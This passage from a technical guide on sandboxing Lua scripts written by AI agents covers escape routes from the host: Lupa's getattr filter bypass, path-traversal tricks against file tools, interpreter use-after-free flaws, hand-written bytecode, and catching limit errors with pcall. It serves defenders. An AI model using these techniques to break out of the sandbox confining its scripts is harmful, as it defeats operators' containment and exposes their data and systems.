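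Live objects are the most convenient to pass and the hardest to review. With Lupa, a script that runs `account.plan = "business"` changes the live Python object, and the change reaches the database if the application later saves that object. The script can also call any of the object's methods, including ones the developer forgot about and ones added in later versions of the class. If the object is a Python dictionary, Lupa treats indexing as a lookup of its entries, so the script can read them all.

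### When the script's own data runs code

Values from the script also need care. A Lua table can have a metatable whose `__index` field is a function, and Lua calls that function when code looks up a field the table doesn't have. If the host does this lookup, the script's function runs in the middle of the host's work.

Suppose `send_report` accepted a table with a recipient and a text, and the host read the recipient once to check it against a list of permitted groups and again to send the mail. A script could supply a table that returns `"support-leads"` the first time and an outsider's address the second time. To prevent this, the host can read each field once into its own variable, check that variable, and use it for the mail.

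Lupa had a related bug. According to its change log, an error inside a script's `__index` function could crash Python when Python looked up a field in a table that used the function. Lupa 2.0 fixed this in April 2023.

### How Lupa's attribute filter failed

Lupa copies numbers and strings into Lua but passes most other Python values, including lists and functions, as live objects. This is risky because an ordinary Python object has attributes that lead to its class and from there to code throughout the process. Lupa therefore lets the host's developers supply an attribute filter, a function that runs whenever Lua code reads or sets an attribute of a Python object and can block the access. A typical filter blocks every name that starts with an underscore, which covers most of Python's internals.

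In April 2026 a security advisory showed that scripts could get around the filter. By default, Lupa gives Lua code a table called `python` that lets scripts call Python's built-in functions. These include `getattr`, which returns the value of an object's attribute given the attribute's name, and `setattr`, which changes that value.

When a script writes `user.name`, Lupa runs the filter before reading the attribute. The filter does not run when the script calls `getattr(user, "name")`, because Lupa only makes the function call and Python reads the attribute inside it.

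OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2613* (2026) describes how a script can start from any Python object the host has exposed, reach a function that runs operating-system commands, and call it with the privileges of the host process. This is a complete escape that involves no memory error. Lupa's developers had assumed that Lua code could read Python attributes only through Lupa's own indexing, but the library also gave scripts Python's `getattr`, which does the same thing. Applying the reachability argument from the previous section would have exposed the problem, because `getattr` can return any attribute of any object the script holds.

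The flaw, CVE-2026-34444, has existed since the filter was added in May 2011. Lua code had been able to use the Python built-ins since August 2010, and developers had no option to withhold them until October 2015. OSV lists every version from 0.1 to 2.6 as affected, although the earliest ones had no filter to bypass.

The filter example in Lupa's documentation also sets two options that withhold the built-ins and `python.eval`, so a developer who copied the whole example was not exposed to this attack. Developers who added the filter but left those options at their defaults were still exposed, so in practice the filter alone gave little protection.

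#### Why the scores differ

OSV lists this flaw with a score of 10.0 under version 3.1 of CVSS, the usual severity scale, and 7.9 under version 4. The version 4 assessment rates the impact on Lupa itself as none and the impact on the systems around it as high, which is consistent with a flaw that exposes the host while leaving the sandbox working.

Red Hat's *CVE-2026-34444* (2026) gives the vulnerability a CVSS 3.1 score of 8.1, because Red Hat judged the attack to be more complex and its effects to stay within one component. Debian's *CVE-2026-34444* labels it a "minor issue" for the stable releases. The risk depends largely on how an application uses Lupa. It is low if the application runs only its developers' own scripts. An application that runs strangers' scripts with the default options could lose control of the whole process, so a score of 10.0 seems about right in that case.

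#### Closing the gap

OSV's mitigation is to withhold the built-ins. A host that runs untrusted scripts should withhold `python.eval` as well, because it evaluates any Python expression that a script passes to it as text:

```python
lua = LuaRuntime(
    register_builtins=False,
    register_eval=False,
    attribute_filter=allow_only_listed_names,
)
```

A host that passes only functions still needs the filter. A Python function is an object, and its attributes give access to the global variables of the module that defines it. Lupa's PyPI page therefore recommends an allow-list of attribute names over a list of forbidden ones.

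The restricted environment from the previous section adds a second barrier because it contains no `python` table. The host can also wrap each Python function in a short Lua function that keeps the Python object in a local variable and forwards the arguments to it. Without the `debug` library, the script can call the wrapper but cannot access the Python object itself.

#### Whether a fixed release exists

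Sources disagree about whether CVE-2026-34444 has been fixed in Lupa. SUSE's *CVE-2026-34444* (2026) lists Lupa 2.7 packages as fixed. GitLab's *CVE-2026-34444* (2026), last updated on 6 May, states that no solution is available. Debian's *Information on source package python-lupa* lists version 2.8 as vulnerable.

The dates may explain part of the disagreement. The flaw became public on 6 April 2026, when 2.6 was the latest version, and Lupa 2.7 came out the next day. "2.6 and earlier" in the advisory could therefore mean every version that existed at the time. The 2.7 change log mentions Lua 5.5 and new build options but no change to the filter, and 2.8 did not change the source or functionality. An operator should treat 2.7 and 2.8 as vulnerable and set the options above, unless a test shows that the filter now covers `getattr` and `setattr`.

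Red Hat released an update on 3 June for the MCP server in Satellite, its system-management product, so the flaw was present in software that connects agents to tools. Red Hat also states that no mitigation meets its criteria for ease of use and wide deployment. This is consistent with OSV's advice, because the option is set in an application's source code and an administrator of a packaged product may be unable to change it.

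### A privileged function as a confused deputy

A host function can also give a script too much access even when the bridge works correctly. A *confused deputy* is a privileged program that uses its own permissions to do something for a caller that lacks them. Host functions are always at risk of this because the scripts that call them have fewer permissions than they do.

Consider a `read_file` tool. In one of the examples on *Tactus*'s package page, an agent gets a tool of this name from a file server, and the operator restricts that server to `/workspace` when starting it. A developer who wrote such a tool from scratch might begin with this:

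```python
def read_file(path):
    return open(path).read()
```

When a script calls a host function that opens any path it is given, the operating system checks the host's permissions, not the script's. The script can therefore read any file the host can read, including the application's configuration, its private keys and other customers' files, even if `io` has been removed from the environment.

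#### Checking the path as text

The obvious repair is to compare the path with the permitted directory:

```python
def read_file(path):
    if not path.startswith("/workspace"):
        raise PermissionError("outside the workspace")
    return open(path).read()
```

This checks only the text of a path, while `open` follows the path through the file system, so a path that passes can still lead outside `/workspace`. The neighbouring directory `/workspace-private` passes because its name begins with the same characters. A path can also start in `/workspace` and leave it through `..`, which stands for the parent directory. A file inside the directory may be a symbolic link that redirects to a file elsewhere.

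A developer can handle each of these by resolving links and `..` parts before comparing whole directory names. However, if another script or tool can write to the directory, it may replace a folder with a link after the check but before the file is opened, and `open` will follow the new link.

Python's own developers have had trouble with this kind of check. The standard library's `tarfile` module has a filter that should keep unpacked files inside a chosen directory. Debian's *CVE-2026-7774* describes how crafted links in an archive could redirect later files outside that directory.

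In a related flaw, CIRCL's *CVE-2026-11940* (2026), the module checked a link at one location and then created it at another. A link that points two levels up stays inside the directory if it is two folders down, but points outside if it is created at the top. This flaw resulted from an incomplete fix for one from 2025, which suggests that path checks for an agent's tools are easy to get wrong.

#### Opening the directory once

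The host can avoid comparing paths by opening the permitted directory before the script starts and looking up every file from there:

```python
def make_read_file(directory):      # a directory that the host has already opened
    def read_file(path):
        return open_beneath(directory, path).read()
    return read_file
```

`open_beneath` stands for a system call that opens a path only if it stays inside the directory, such as `openat2` on Linux with the flag `RESOLVE_BENEATH`. The kernel follows the path one part at a time and rejects it if any part leads outside, whether through `..`, an absolute path or a symbolic link. The check and the opening happen in one operation, so another program cannot swap in a link after the check. The older `openat` also takes an open directory, but it is not a substitute because it accepts absolute paths and follows `..` out of the directory.

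This version of `read_file` works from a handle to one directory instead of using the host's permission to read the whole disk. The host can make a separate `read_file` for each tenant, using a handle to that tenant's directory. The script doesn't need access to the handle, which stays in a private variable of the function.

The directory must hold only files that the script may read. Tactus limits its file functions to the working directory, and its container gives a workflow access to the user's current directory by default. The configuration example on the package page stores OpenAI and AWS keys in `.tactus/config.yml`. If that file is in the shared directory, a correctly confined `read_file` may return the keys. The developers advise turning off the default directory for untrusted workflows and sharing only what they need. A hard link, which gives an existing file a second name, can also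 make an outside file appear in the directory, and `RESOLVE_BENEATH` does not detect this.

### Reviewing a host function

A reviewer has to read the body of every function in the script's environment, because the names and descriptions say little about what the code can do. For the two remaining functions of the refund script, the review might look like this:

| What to check | `search_tickets` | `send_report` |
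|---|---|---|
| Permissions | its database login can read tickets and cannot write | it can mail a fixed list of groups and no other address |
| Identity | the host supplies the tenant | the host supplies the tenant and the sender |
| Arguments | the database receives the search text as data, never as part of a command, and the number of results has a maximum | the group is on the list, and the text has a maximum length |
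| Result | a copy of selected fields, with no Python objects at any level | a plain `true` |
| Errors | no query text or server address | no mail-server details |

A host function can pass a script's argument on to another interpreter. If `search_tickets` pastes the search text into a database command, a script can add its own commands, and the database will run them with the host's login. Functions that build shell commands have the same problem.

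The reviewer should then look for other ways to do what the host meant to forbid, such as the use of `getattr` to get around Lupa's filter. One Lua runtime, whose source is published on Docs.rs, has separate switches for shell commands, web requests and calls to the host's native tools. By default, shell commands and web requests are off and native tool calls are on. If one of those tools fetches web pages, the script has network access even with web requests switched off.

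Reviews also go out of date. If somebody adds a `password_reset_token` column to the accounts table, a function that copies the whole record will start giving the token to every script, even though the function's own code hasn't changed. A function that returns selected fields will still return the same ones.

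## Memory errors inside the interpreter

A script may escape even if its environment contains only the three tools and three standard functions of the refund example, and every tool checks its arguments and returns plain copies. The reachability argument assumes that the interpreter follows the rules of the Lua language, but the standard interpreter is written in C, which does not stop a program from reading or writing outside the memory it has set aside for a value.

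### What a memory error bypasses

A script's Lua values sit in the host process's memory, alongside the application's data. A table is a block of memory that contains the addresses of other blocks, and the value for a function written in C contains the address of machine code. Lua has no operation that turns a number into a usable address, but only the interpreter's own code enforces that rule.

A script that can trigger a memory error in the interpreter may be able to read the application's passwords or another customer's records directly from memory. It may also be able to change which machine code the process runs next, after which it can do anything the application can do. Withholding `os.execute` no longer helps at that point, because machine code can call the operating system to start a program without going through Lua. Many memory errors only crash the process, but it can take an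 expert a long time to find out whether a given bug allows more than that.

Most of the flaws below are *use-after-free* errors. Lua scripts do not free memory themselves. Instead, the interpreter's garbage collector frees the memory of values that nothing refers to any more, so that it can be reused. If the interpreter's C code has kept the address of a freed value and later uses it, the code treats whatever now occupies that memory as the old value. In the refund script, for example, the interpreter might free the string `"refund"` too early, store part of an account record in the same place, and then read the record as if it were the string. This usually produces nonsense or a crash, but it is dangerous when the script's author can influence what ends up in the reused memory.

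### The Redis flaw of 2025

On 16 May 2025, at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin, researchers from the security company Wiz reported a use-after-free through which a Lua script could take over a Redis server. Redis published a fix on 3 October, 20 weeks later. The flaw, CVE-2025-49844, has a severity score of 10.0, and according to Wiz's *RediShell* it is the first critical vulnerability in Redis. (The 10.0 of 2022 belonged to Debian's packaging.)

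In Redis's *Security Advisory*, Lakhani (2025) explains that a specially crafted script could trigger the use-after-free error by manipulating the garbage collector. Zero Day Initiative, which organises the Pwn2Own contest, reports in *(Pwn2Own) Redis Lua Use-After-Free Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) that the interpreter handled certain strings without checking that the object it was working on still existed. OSV's *CVE-2025-49844* lists `luaY_parser`, the function that compiles Lua source, among the code changed by the fix. Every script has to pass through the parser, so restricting the environment table cannot block access to it.

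Redis's allow-list of global names and read-only library tables did not prevent the attack. The abstract of *From 2-Bit Reset to 0-Click RCE in Redis*, a 2025 Hexacon talk by the people who found the flaw, reports a 100% success rate despite several standard processor and operating-system protections against memory errors.

Wiz gives the bug's age as about 13 years, and the talk's abstract gives it as 15. The lower figure fits with Redis gaining Lua scripting in 2012. Either way, the bug was in a widely used open-source program for more than a decade, and Lakhani lists every release with Lua scripting as affected.

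#### Who could use it

Redis describes the attacker as a logged-in user, while Zero Day Initiative scores the flaw at 9.8 and says an attack requires no authentication. Both can be right, because many Redis servers have no password. Wiz counted about 330,000 Redis servers exposed to the internet, about 60,000 of them with no authentication configured. The official Redis container does not require a password by default, and 57% of the cloud environments Wiz examined install Redis from a container image.

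The distinction hardly matters for a platform that runs agents' scripts, because Redis describes the attacker as someone with permission to run Lua, and such a platform gives every script that permission by design.

Redis 8.2.2 fixed both this memory error and the unlocked string metatable described earlier. The metatable flaw exposed only the database, while the memory error exposed the whole server process and any keys and files that process could read.

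#### Fixing it

Redis patched its main supported versions at the same time, and the maintainers of Valkey, a database derived from Redis's code, released their own patch the same day. Administrators who could not upgrade had no setting that removed the flaw while keeping scripting available. The workaround given on the security mailing list Openwall (2025) was to stop users from running Lua scripts.

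Some customers who upgraded promptly stayed vulnerable because Redis's advisory listed the wrong build as fixed for one branch of its commercial edition. Redis first listed 7.22.2-12, then 7.22.2-14, and corrected this to 7.22.2-20 on 30 October. It had no evidence from its cloud service or customer reports that anyone had exploited the flaw.

### A flaw between scripting and replication

In May 2026 Redis disclosed five more vulnerabilities, one of which, CVE-2026-23631, was another use-after-free involving Lua. Lakhani (2026), in *Security advisory*, again warns that it could let a script's author run machine code on the server, but an attack needs more than permission to run scripts:

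- The server must be a replica, a copy of the database that keeps itself up to date from another server, the master.
- The replica must accept writes from users, or the attacker must be able to switch that setting on.
- The attacker must exploit the process by which the replica synchronises with its master.

Debian's *CVE-2026-23631* notes that in Valkey, which has the same flaw, the function that receives the master's data does not check whether a long-running command, such as a slow script, is still in progress. This suggests that the mistake lay in how Redis combines replication with scripting, not in Lua's own code. Any host that can shut down or replace an interpreter while a script is unfinished has to avoid the same mistake.

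The preconditions explain the moderate score of 6.1 under CVSS version 4, although Wiz's *CVE-2026-23631* also gives 8.1 under version 3.1. OSV's *CVE-2026-23631* (2026) lists version 8.6.3 as fixed, and Redis also patched several older release lines. Debian's maintainers left the flaw unfixed in Debian 11, an old release, because the fix would have required too many other changes. An agent platform that doesn't use Redis avoids this replication flaw. If it embeds Lua, it may still be exposed to the 2025 flaw, which Wiz traces to the Lua interpreter itself. The fix for that flaw includes a change to Lua's parser, so the platform's developers should check whether their copy of Lua contains the same parser code.

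### Memory errors in Lua's own bug list

*Lua Bugs*, the official list of every known bug in each Lua release, has 72 entries for versions 5.4.0 to 5.5.0, and about 18 of them describe memory errors. This count includes entries whose text reports a crash, a read or write past the end of a buffer, or the use of memory that the interpreter has already reclaimed or invalidated. It excludes arithmetic overflow and bugs that only exhaust the C stack, the memory in which C code keeps track of its function calls. A few entries are borderline, so another reader might count 16 or 20.

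A strict sandbox blocks the published examples for about half of these errors, because those examples use bytecode, the `debug` library, `io.popen`, `os.exit` or `os.setlocale`, all of which the allow-lists described earlier leave out. A small environment therefore reduces the interpreter's exposure but cannot remove it. One of the remaining errors was a buffer overflow on 32-bit machines that a script could cause just by joining strings, which almost any useful program has to do.

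Errors are less frequent in the latest releases. Version 5.4.0 accounts for at least six of the 18, while the 19 entries for versions 5.4.7, 5.4.8 and 5.5.0 include only one or two. This is encouraging, but researchers have had less time to examine the newer versions, and bugs can go unnoticed for a long time. In 2023 a contributor reported a read overflow in string comparison that had been in Lua since at least version 5.0, released in 2003.

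The list describes bugs and patches but not what an attacker could do with them. Security databases cover this inconsistently. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-47116 · Julia · Lua Jll* (2026) describes a use-after-free in the garbage collector of Lua 5.4.0 to 5.4.3 as a way to escape the sandbox, but gives no severity rating. Julia's *JLSEC-2026-559* scores a related bug in 5.4.3 at 7.5 and lists loss of availability as its only effect.

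#### Old copies inside applications

A fix in Lua reaches users only when the host's developers update their copy, which can take years. Wiz's *CVE-2026-24827* reports that the developers of Commander Genius, a program for playing the old Commander Keen games, had copied Lua's source files into the project without a 2022 patch for a memory error, and did not add the patch until 29 December 2025.

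Lua 5.1 is harder to keep patched because its last release was in 2012. Redis's developers and others who still use it must find relevant fixes in newer versions and adapt them. An operator choosing a Lua runtime for agents should find out which version of Lua it contains and who applies security patches.

### Why untrusted bytecode is unsafe

Lua compiles a script into bytecode before running it. The compiler assigns a function's local variables to numbered slots, reserves as many slots as the function needs, and produces instructions that refer to the slots by number. The interpreter does not check these numbers at run time, because checks would slow down every step and the compiler never produces a wrong number.

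Somebody who writes bytecode by hand can break that assumption. An instruction may refer to a slot that doesn't exist, and the interpreter will then read or write memory that belongs to something else. All the rules of the language depend on the compiler in this way, so accepting bytecode from a script in effect lets the script's author bypass them.

According to LuaJIT's FAQ, malicious bytecode can trivially crash both LuaJIT and standard Lua. LuaJIT's developers deliberately do not verify bytecode and ask people not to report such crashes as bugs. Luau's developers consider bytecode hard to validate.

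| Runtime | Bytecode supplied by a script | What the host should do |
|---|---|---|
| Lua 5.1 | `load` and `loadstring` accept it | withhold both functions, and reject any script that begins with the bytecode marker |
| Lua 5.2 and later | `load` accepts it unless the mode is `"t"` | use `"t"`, including in any version of `load` that it gives to scripts |
| LuaJIT | the loading functions accept it unless the mode forbids it | set the mode to source text only |
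| Luau | `loadstring` rejects it, and `string.dump` does not exist | run only bytecode from the Luau compiler |

The sandbox.lua library on GitHub cannot block bytecode under Lua 5.1, which its README calls "a huge limitation".

Hosts sometimes store bytecode to avoid recompiling scripts. Luau's developers recommend signing or encrypting it, because anyone who can alter it in storage or on the network can attack the interpreter. An agent platform can avoid the problem by storing source text instead, since compiling ten lines of Lua takes very little time.

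### LuaJIT and generated machine code

LuaJIT's foreign-function interface (FFI) library lets Lua code call C functions and use C data structures without a wrapper written in C. According to the LuaJIT reference, the library follows the rules of C as closely as possible. That includes pointers, and C does not check whether a pointer refers to memory the program should be using. A script that can load this library can therefore read and write the host's memory with documented features, without needing a bug in the interpreter.

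LuaJIT's developers call its FFI library "inherently unsafe". A host that runs untrusted scripts must withhold the library and check that no Lua module available to the script exposes it or anything made with it. For example, a module that returns a raw C pointer may give the script more access than the module's author intended.

LuaJIT can introduce memory errors through its just-in-time compiler, which translates frequently used parts of a script into machine code while the script runs. To make that code faster, the compiler omits checks that its analysis marks as unnecessary, such as whether a value is still a table. If the analysis is wrong, the machine code can misuse memory even when the script is valid Lua source and never uses FFI or bytecode. LuaJIT's interpreter is also written in assembly language, with a separate version for each type of processor, so reviewers have more low-level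 code to check than in standard Lua.

Few agent scripts benefit much from this speed. The refund script makes 202 calls to databases and mail servers and spends most of its time waiting for responses. Unless a workflow does heavy computation in Lua, the standard interpreter or a slower, safer one is the better choice.

According to the FAQ, Lua code can "maybe" be sandboxed safely, but only with an extremely restricted subset of Lua and relentless scrutiny of every function the host offers. The FAQ recommends confining the process instead. This advice, from people who built a Lua implementation, is hard to reconcile with the Tactus developers' statement that Lua "was designed for" sandboxing.

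### Fuzzing and a smaller language

Luau's developers are more confident and describe their runtime as safe to embed. They base this partly on fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watches for crashes and memory errors. Fuzzing is good at finding combinations that no programmer would think to test, but it covers only some of the possible inputs. The developers have no formal proof of safety, and they accept that the compiler and the standard library, both written in C++, could contain exploitable flaws.

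Luau's developers also dropped finalizers, the cleanup code described earlier, partly for memory safety. In standard Lua, a script may still hold an object after its finalizer has run, so every host function that accepts such an object must handle the case where it has been destroyed. Luau allows only the host to define cleanup code, and runs it immediately before freeing the object's memory. At least four of the memory errors in Lua's official list involve finalizers, which suggests that dropping them removed a source of bugs.

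Fuzzing used to take a lot of expert work for each program. CERT Polska (2026), Poland's computer emergency response team, now uses a language model to read a library's documentation, write the test programs, analyse the crashes and draft reports for the maintainers. Its first campaigns found vulnerabilities in widely used open-source software. A small Lua project that might otherwise have no fuzzing could use the same method to test its interpreter and bridge.

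### Whether these bugs are still rare

Luau's developers say that exploitable vulnerabilities are very rare in practice and that people usually find and fix them quickly. The claim that they are rare depends on how hard people have looked for them, and AI made that search much easier in 2026.

Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a bug in standard Lua, present since version 5.3 (2015). Anthropic's *ANT-2026-CAH7XGSQ · lua/lua* describes a counter that should stop Lua's pattern-matching code from calling itself too many times. After certain errors the counter kept its old value, so a later match could exhaust the C stack and crash the host. Lua's developers fixed this by resetting the counter before every match. Both Anthropic and the outside firm that checked the report rated the bug's severity low, because a protected area of memory at the end of the stack makes the process crash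 before it can overwrite other data.

A single minor finding in Lua offers little reassurance, because Anthropic keeps the names of affected projects secret until a disclosure period has ended. Its public records therefore don't show how many other Lua bugs its models have found.

A more serious example is CVE-2026-23479, a use-after-free in Redis's C code found by Xint Code, an autonomous AI tool from the security company Theori. The team behind the tool demonstrated a working attack in December 2025. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack used Redis's scripting command along with several others, although the bug was outside Lua. Removing the attacker's permission to change the server's configuration would have stopped that attack but left the bug in place.

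By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of those vulnerabilities, or about 12%. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the models' findings and confirmed 94.2% as real, though some reports went to maintainers without this review.

VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, points out that several entries were for bugs patched before Anthropic reported them, so somebody else may have found those bugs independently. The Lua bug fits this pattern. Its patch came out on 31 March, and according to Anthropic's record, the report went to the maintainer on 9 April.

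Making bugs easier to find should eventually help defenders. According to a statement published by LWN (2026), attackers benefit when finding a bug takes laborious human work, because they need only one while defenders have to find them all. If machines can find every bug that people can, defenders can remove all of those bugs. This argument is strongest for projects with enough staff to act on the reports. It is weaker for an application with an old copy of Lua in its source tree, because attackers can learn from each published fix where to look in copies that lack it.

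Agent platforms face an additional risk because a language model writes the scripts. A host that runs code from a very capable model, or from a stranger with access to one, can no longer assume that bugs in the interpreter are too difficult or tedious to find.

### Interpreters in memory-safe languages

A host can avoid most memory errors by using an interpreter written in a language that prevents them. Lua.ex, for example, is written in Elixir and runs on the Erlang virtual machine. A script's tables and strings are ordinary Elixir values, and Elixir code cannot read past the end of a value or use it after it has been freed. A mistake in Lua.ex, like a gap in the deny-list, can still give a script the wrong value or a function it should not have, but the mistake cannot by itself expose arbitrary memory.

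Clua applies the same idea to Clojure, a language that runs on the Java virtual machine. Its announcement, *Clua 0.1.1*, describes a Lua 5.5 interpreter whose scripts cannot access files, the network or the virtual machine's internals unless the host provides that access. The project is very new, and its developer was still asking readers what guarantees they would expect. The announcement cites no security review, so the main argument for Clua's safety is the language it is written in.

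These interpreters still depend on a lot of C and C++ code. The Erlang and Java virtual machines are large native programs with their own just-in-time compilers, and a memory error in either one could affect the Lua interpreter running on it. An attacker would have to trigger that error through the operations the Lua interpreter performs, which is harder than attacking a C interpreter directly. Native extensions also bring back the risk of memory errors when a host function calls a C library.

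Users disagree about how much protection this provides. In *Running user entered code in a sandbox?*, a thread on an Elixir forum, one contributor argues that Lua can control what a script does but cannot provide real isolation, and recommends virtual machines. Another view is that Luerl, a Lua implementation in Erlang, should be safe as long as scripts have no input or output functions. Neither view is backed by a cited attack or test. The second is reasonable for the interpreter alone, but agent scripts that call tools do have input and output functions.

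Rust also prevents most memory errors, except in sections that a programmer has marked as `unsafe`. Anthropic's list of AI-discovered bugs includes a use-after-free in a Rust source file of Suricata, a network security program that combines Rust with C, and an out-of-bounds write in Firecracker, a microVM program written in Rust. Some "Rust Lua runtimes" implement the interpreter in Rust, while others are Rust wrappers around the standard C interpreter and inherit all of its bugs, so developers should check which kind they are using.

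Luau's developers considered a safer language such as Rust but concluded that it would make their performance target difficult to reach. Performance is a good reason to avoid such a language on a game platform, where scripts must finish their work many times a second, but it matters much less for scripts that mostly wait for tools. A host that needs the C interpreter for compatibility can compile it to WebAssembly, which confines it to a separate region of memory.

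### Moving the interpreter to its own process

LuaJIT's developers instead recommend assuming that the interpreter will fail and running it in a process with nothing worth stealing. *Sandbox* describes a working example in sn0int, a tool for gathering publicly available information that runs Lua scripts only in a child process. sn0int's restricted library is the first defence, and the developers assume that an attacker can call any function in it with any arguments. On Linux, they add operating-system restrictions meant to protect the machine even if the attacker takes complete control of the child process.

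For the refund script, the host application would keep the database login and mail connection. The child process would contain only the interpreter, the script and the data the script has received. When the script calls `get_account`, the child sends a message to the host, which runs the query and returns the plan and owner. A memory error in Lua would then expose the child's memory but not the database password.

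This works only if the child has nothing else. On Unix systems, a process created with `fork` starts with a copy of its parent's memory, including any passwords in it, so the host should start a fresh program. The host should also clear the child's environment variables and close files the child does not need. Even then, the child normally runs under the same user account as the host and can open the same files, unless the operating system or a container restricts it.

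The separation makes tool calls slower, because each of the script's 202 calls becomes an exchange of messages between two processes. The added delay is usually small compared with a database query over a network. The bridge also needs more work, because it can no longer pass live objects and must convert every value to a message and back.

Any check that protects the host must also run on the host's side. An attacker who controls the child process can bypass Lua wrappers and send messages with any function name and arguments. If a Lua wrapper limits `send_report` to approved groups, the host must apply the same limit when the request arrives.

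## Limits on running time and memory

A script that has no access to files and triggers no memory error can still stop the host. Suppose a model writes the refund script with a `while` loop and omits the line that moves on to the next ticket. If the interpreter runs on the host's main thread, the host's call to the script never returns and the application stops responding to all users. If the loop also adds an entry to `overdue` on every pass, the process uses more and more memory until the operating system kills it.

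This is resource exhaustion, not an escape, because the script gains no ability that the host withheld and reads nobody else's data. According to Luau's developers, running out of memory doesn't cause memory-safety errors, and at worst the operating system terminates the host process. That is still serious for a platform with many customers, because all their workflows stop at once.

### Counting the script's work

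Standard Lua has no built-in time limit, but its debug interface lets the host install a count hook, a function that Lua calls each time a set number of instructions has run. The hook can raise an error once the script reaches its instruction limit. The sandbox.lua library on GitHub works this way, with a default limit of 500,000 instructions.

According to the *Lua 5.5 Reference Manual*, a count hook can also pause a script by yielding if the script runs in a coroutine. This allows a host to switch between many scripts on one thread.

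A loop inside a coroutine may also escape the quota. Donnelly (2010), in *Lua hits OSDI 2010*, a message to the Lua mailing list, explains that a new coroutine inherits a hook written in C but does not run a hook set from Lua code. Because sandbox.lua is written entirely in Lua, anyone using it should test whether its quota stops such a loop.

Luau and Lua.ex check less often. Luau's interrupt calls a host function at function calls and loop iterations. This is usually enough, because Lua code can run for a long time only by repeating something. Roblox uses the interrupt to limit scripts in Studio, its game editor, to 10 seconds, a limit users can change in the settings. When a player closes the game client, Roblox interrupts any script still running one second later.

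Lua.ex's `max_instructions` option is off by default. It counts loop iterations and function calls, so a budget of 1,000 allows roughly 1,000 of them, however many instructions run in between. According to HexDocs' *Changelog*, the option arrived in a release candidate for version 1.0 in June 2026. Puck still requires version 0.4, so it has to rely on a timeout instead.

This kind of budget gives the same result on a busy server as on an idle one, so failures are easy to reproduce. But it doesn't count time spent waiting for tools. If `get_account` takes 5 milliseconds, a script that calls it a million times runs for 83 minutes and still fits within the budget of 10,000,000 that HexDocs uses in its final example, so the host should also limit the number of calls to each tool.

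### Long calls into native code

Lua's count hook runs only while Lua is executing a Lua function. If a script calls a function written in C, the count stops until that function returns.

Donnelly (2008) reports in *Using debugging hooks as a 'watchdog' on code execution?* that he learned this from a chat bot that ran code for its users. Functions such as `string.find` and `table.concat` could keep the processor busy indefinitely, and a hook could not interrupt them. The pattern matcher behind `string.find` tries possible matches one after another, and for some patterns the number of attempts grows very steeply with the length of the text. In his 2010 message, Donnelly calls hooks "basically worthless" once a sandbox includes the string library. Even the refund script's small environment includes the string library, because a script can reach its functions through any string.

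Luau has the same gap, because its interrupt can't run until a C function finishes. LuaSandbox's developers narrowed the gap in their own sandbox by changing `string.match` to check for a timeout while it runs, according to PHP's documentation.

golua's *Safe Execution Environments (alpha)*, the documentation of a Lua interpreter for the Go language, describes a more thorough solution. Built-in functions request processor time before each piece of work, and golua ends the run if too little is left. A host can also require that every Go function a script calls does the same. Any function whose developer has not declared that it complies then returns an error, so a newly added tool is unavailable until somebody has considered its running time. However, golua takes the developer's word for it.

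#### LuaJIT's compiled loops

Under LuaJIT, even a plain Lua loop can escape a count hook, because compiled code doesn't run hooks by default. According to LuaJIT's FAQ, this is why Ctrl-C sometimes fails to stop a program, since the key press installs a hook that a tight compiled loop never runs. The quota in sandbox.lua is not available under LuaJIT.

A host can turn off LuaJIT's compiler, or build LuaJIT with an option that adds hook checks to compiled code, but code then runs more slowly. *build* (Munkin, 2022), a patch for the database server Tarantool, adds a setting for that option to the project's build system.

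### Scripts that catch the limit error

Most of these limits stop a script by raising an error, and a script with access to `pcall` can catch that error, even by accident. For example, a careful model might wrap each `get_account` call in `pcall` so that one missing account doesn't stop the whole report. If the budget runs out during a lookup, the script treats the limit error as another missing account and goes on to the next ticket.

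Scripts can catch Lua.ex's budget error in this way, which HexDocs presents as a convenience. LuaSandbox's developers designed its `pcall` and `xpcall` not to catch timeouts. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, scripts on Wikimedia's sites also cannot catch a failed memory allocation, although standard Lua would allow it.

A host that uses standard Lua can get a similar result by giving the script a wrapper in place of the real `pcall`:

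```lua
local function script_pcall(f, ...)
  local result = table.pack(pcall(f, ...))
  if over_limit() then error("limit exceeded", 0) end
  return table.unpack(result, 1, result.n)
end
```

The host function `over_limit` returns true once the script has reached its limit. The script can catch ordinary errors as usual, but a limit error passes through every `pcall` wrapper until it reaches the host's own `pcall`. `coroutine.resume` also catches errors, so it needs a similar wrapper.

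`xpcall` is harder to handle because it lets the script supply a function that runs when an error occurs. If a hook raises the error, that function runs before the hook has finished. Lua turns off hooks while one is running, so a loop in the function would not be counted. The simplest fix is to withhold `xpcall`, which few agent scripts need.

### Capping memory

Lua requests all memory for an interpreter state through one function, the allocator, which the host supplies when it creates the state. The allocator can keep a running total and refuse requests that would exceed a cap:

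```c
void *capped_alloc(void *ud, void *ptr, size_t osize, size_t nsize) {
  struct budget *b = ud;
  size_t old = ptr ? osize : 0;
  if (nsize == 0) { free(ptr); b->used -= old; return NULL; }
  if (nsize > old && nsize - old > b->limit - b->used) return NULL;
  void *p = realloc(ptr, nsize);
  if (p) b->used += nsize - old;
  return p;
}
```

`osize` and `nsize` are a memory block's old and new sizes. When Lua requests a new block, `osize` holds the type of object instead of a size, so the code counts the old size as zero. If the allocator returns `NULL`, Lua raises a memory error.

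The cap works whether the script uses up memory in one huge request or in millions of small ones. But it covers only Lua's own data. If `search_tickets` loads a million rows into the host's memory before copying 200 of them into Lua, only those 200 count toward the cap.

A memory cap can crash the host if the host's code doesn't handle failed allocations. Suppose a script fills its memory almost to the limit and returns normally. The host then uses Lua's C functions to build a table for the next step, and the allocation fails. If the host makes that call outside a protected call such as `lua_pcall`, nothing catches the error and Lua aborts the whole application. The host should therefore do any work that might allocate memory inside a protected call.

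Golua also caps memory but mostly counts what a script has allocated, without subtracting what the garbage collector frees. A loop that creates and discards a small table on each pass will eventually reach the limit, even if it never holds more than a few tables at once. This is safe for the host, but a long-running script needs a generous limit.

#### Checking a request before granting it

Lua.ex runs on the Erlang virtual machine and has no allocator for the host to replace. Instead, several of its library functions calculate the size of a result before creating it. If a script calls `string.rep` to build a string of 10¹⁵ characters, Lua.ex raises an error within microseconds. By default, it rejects any string over about 256 MiB, and it rejects any attempt to unpack more than 10 million table entries at once.

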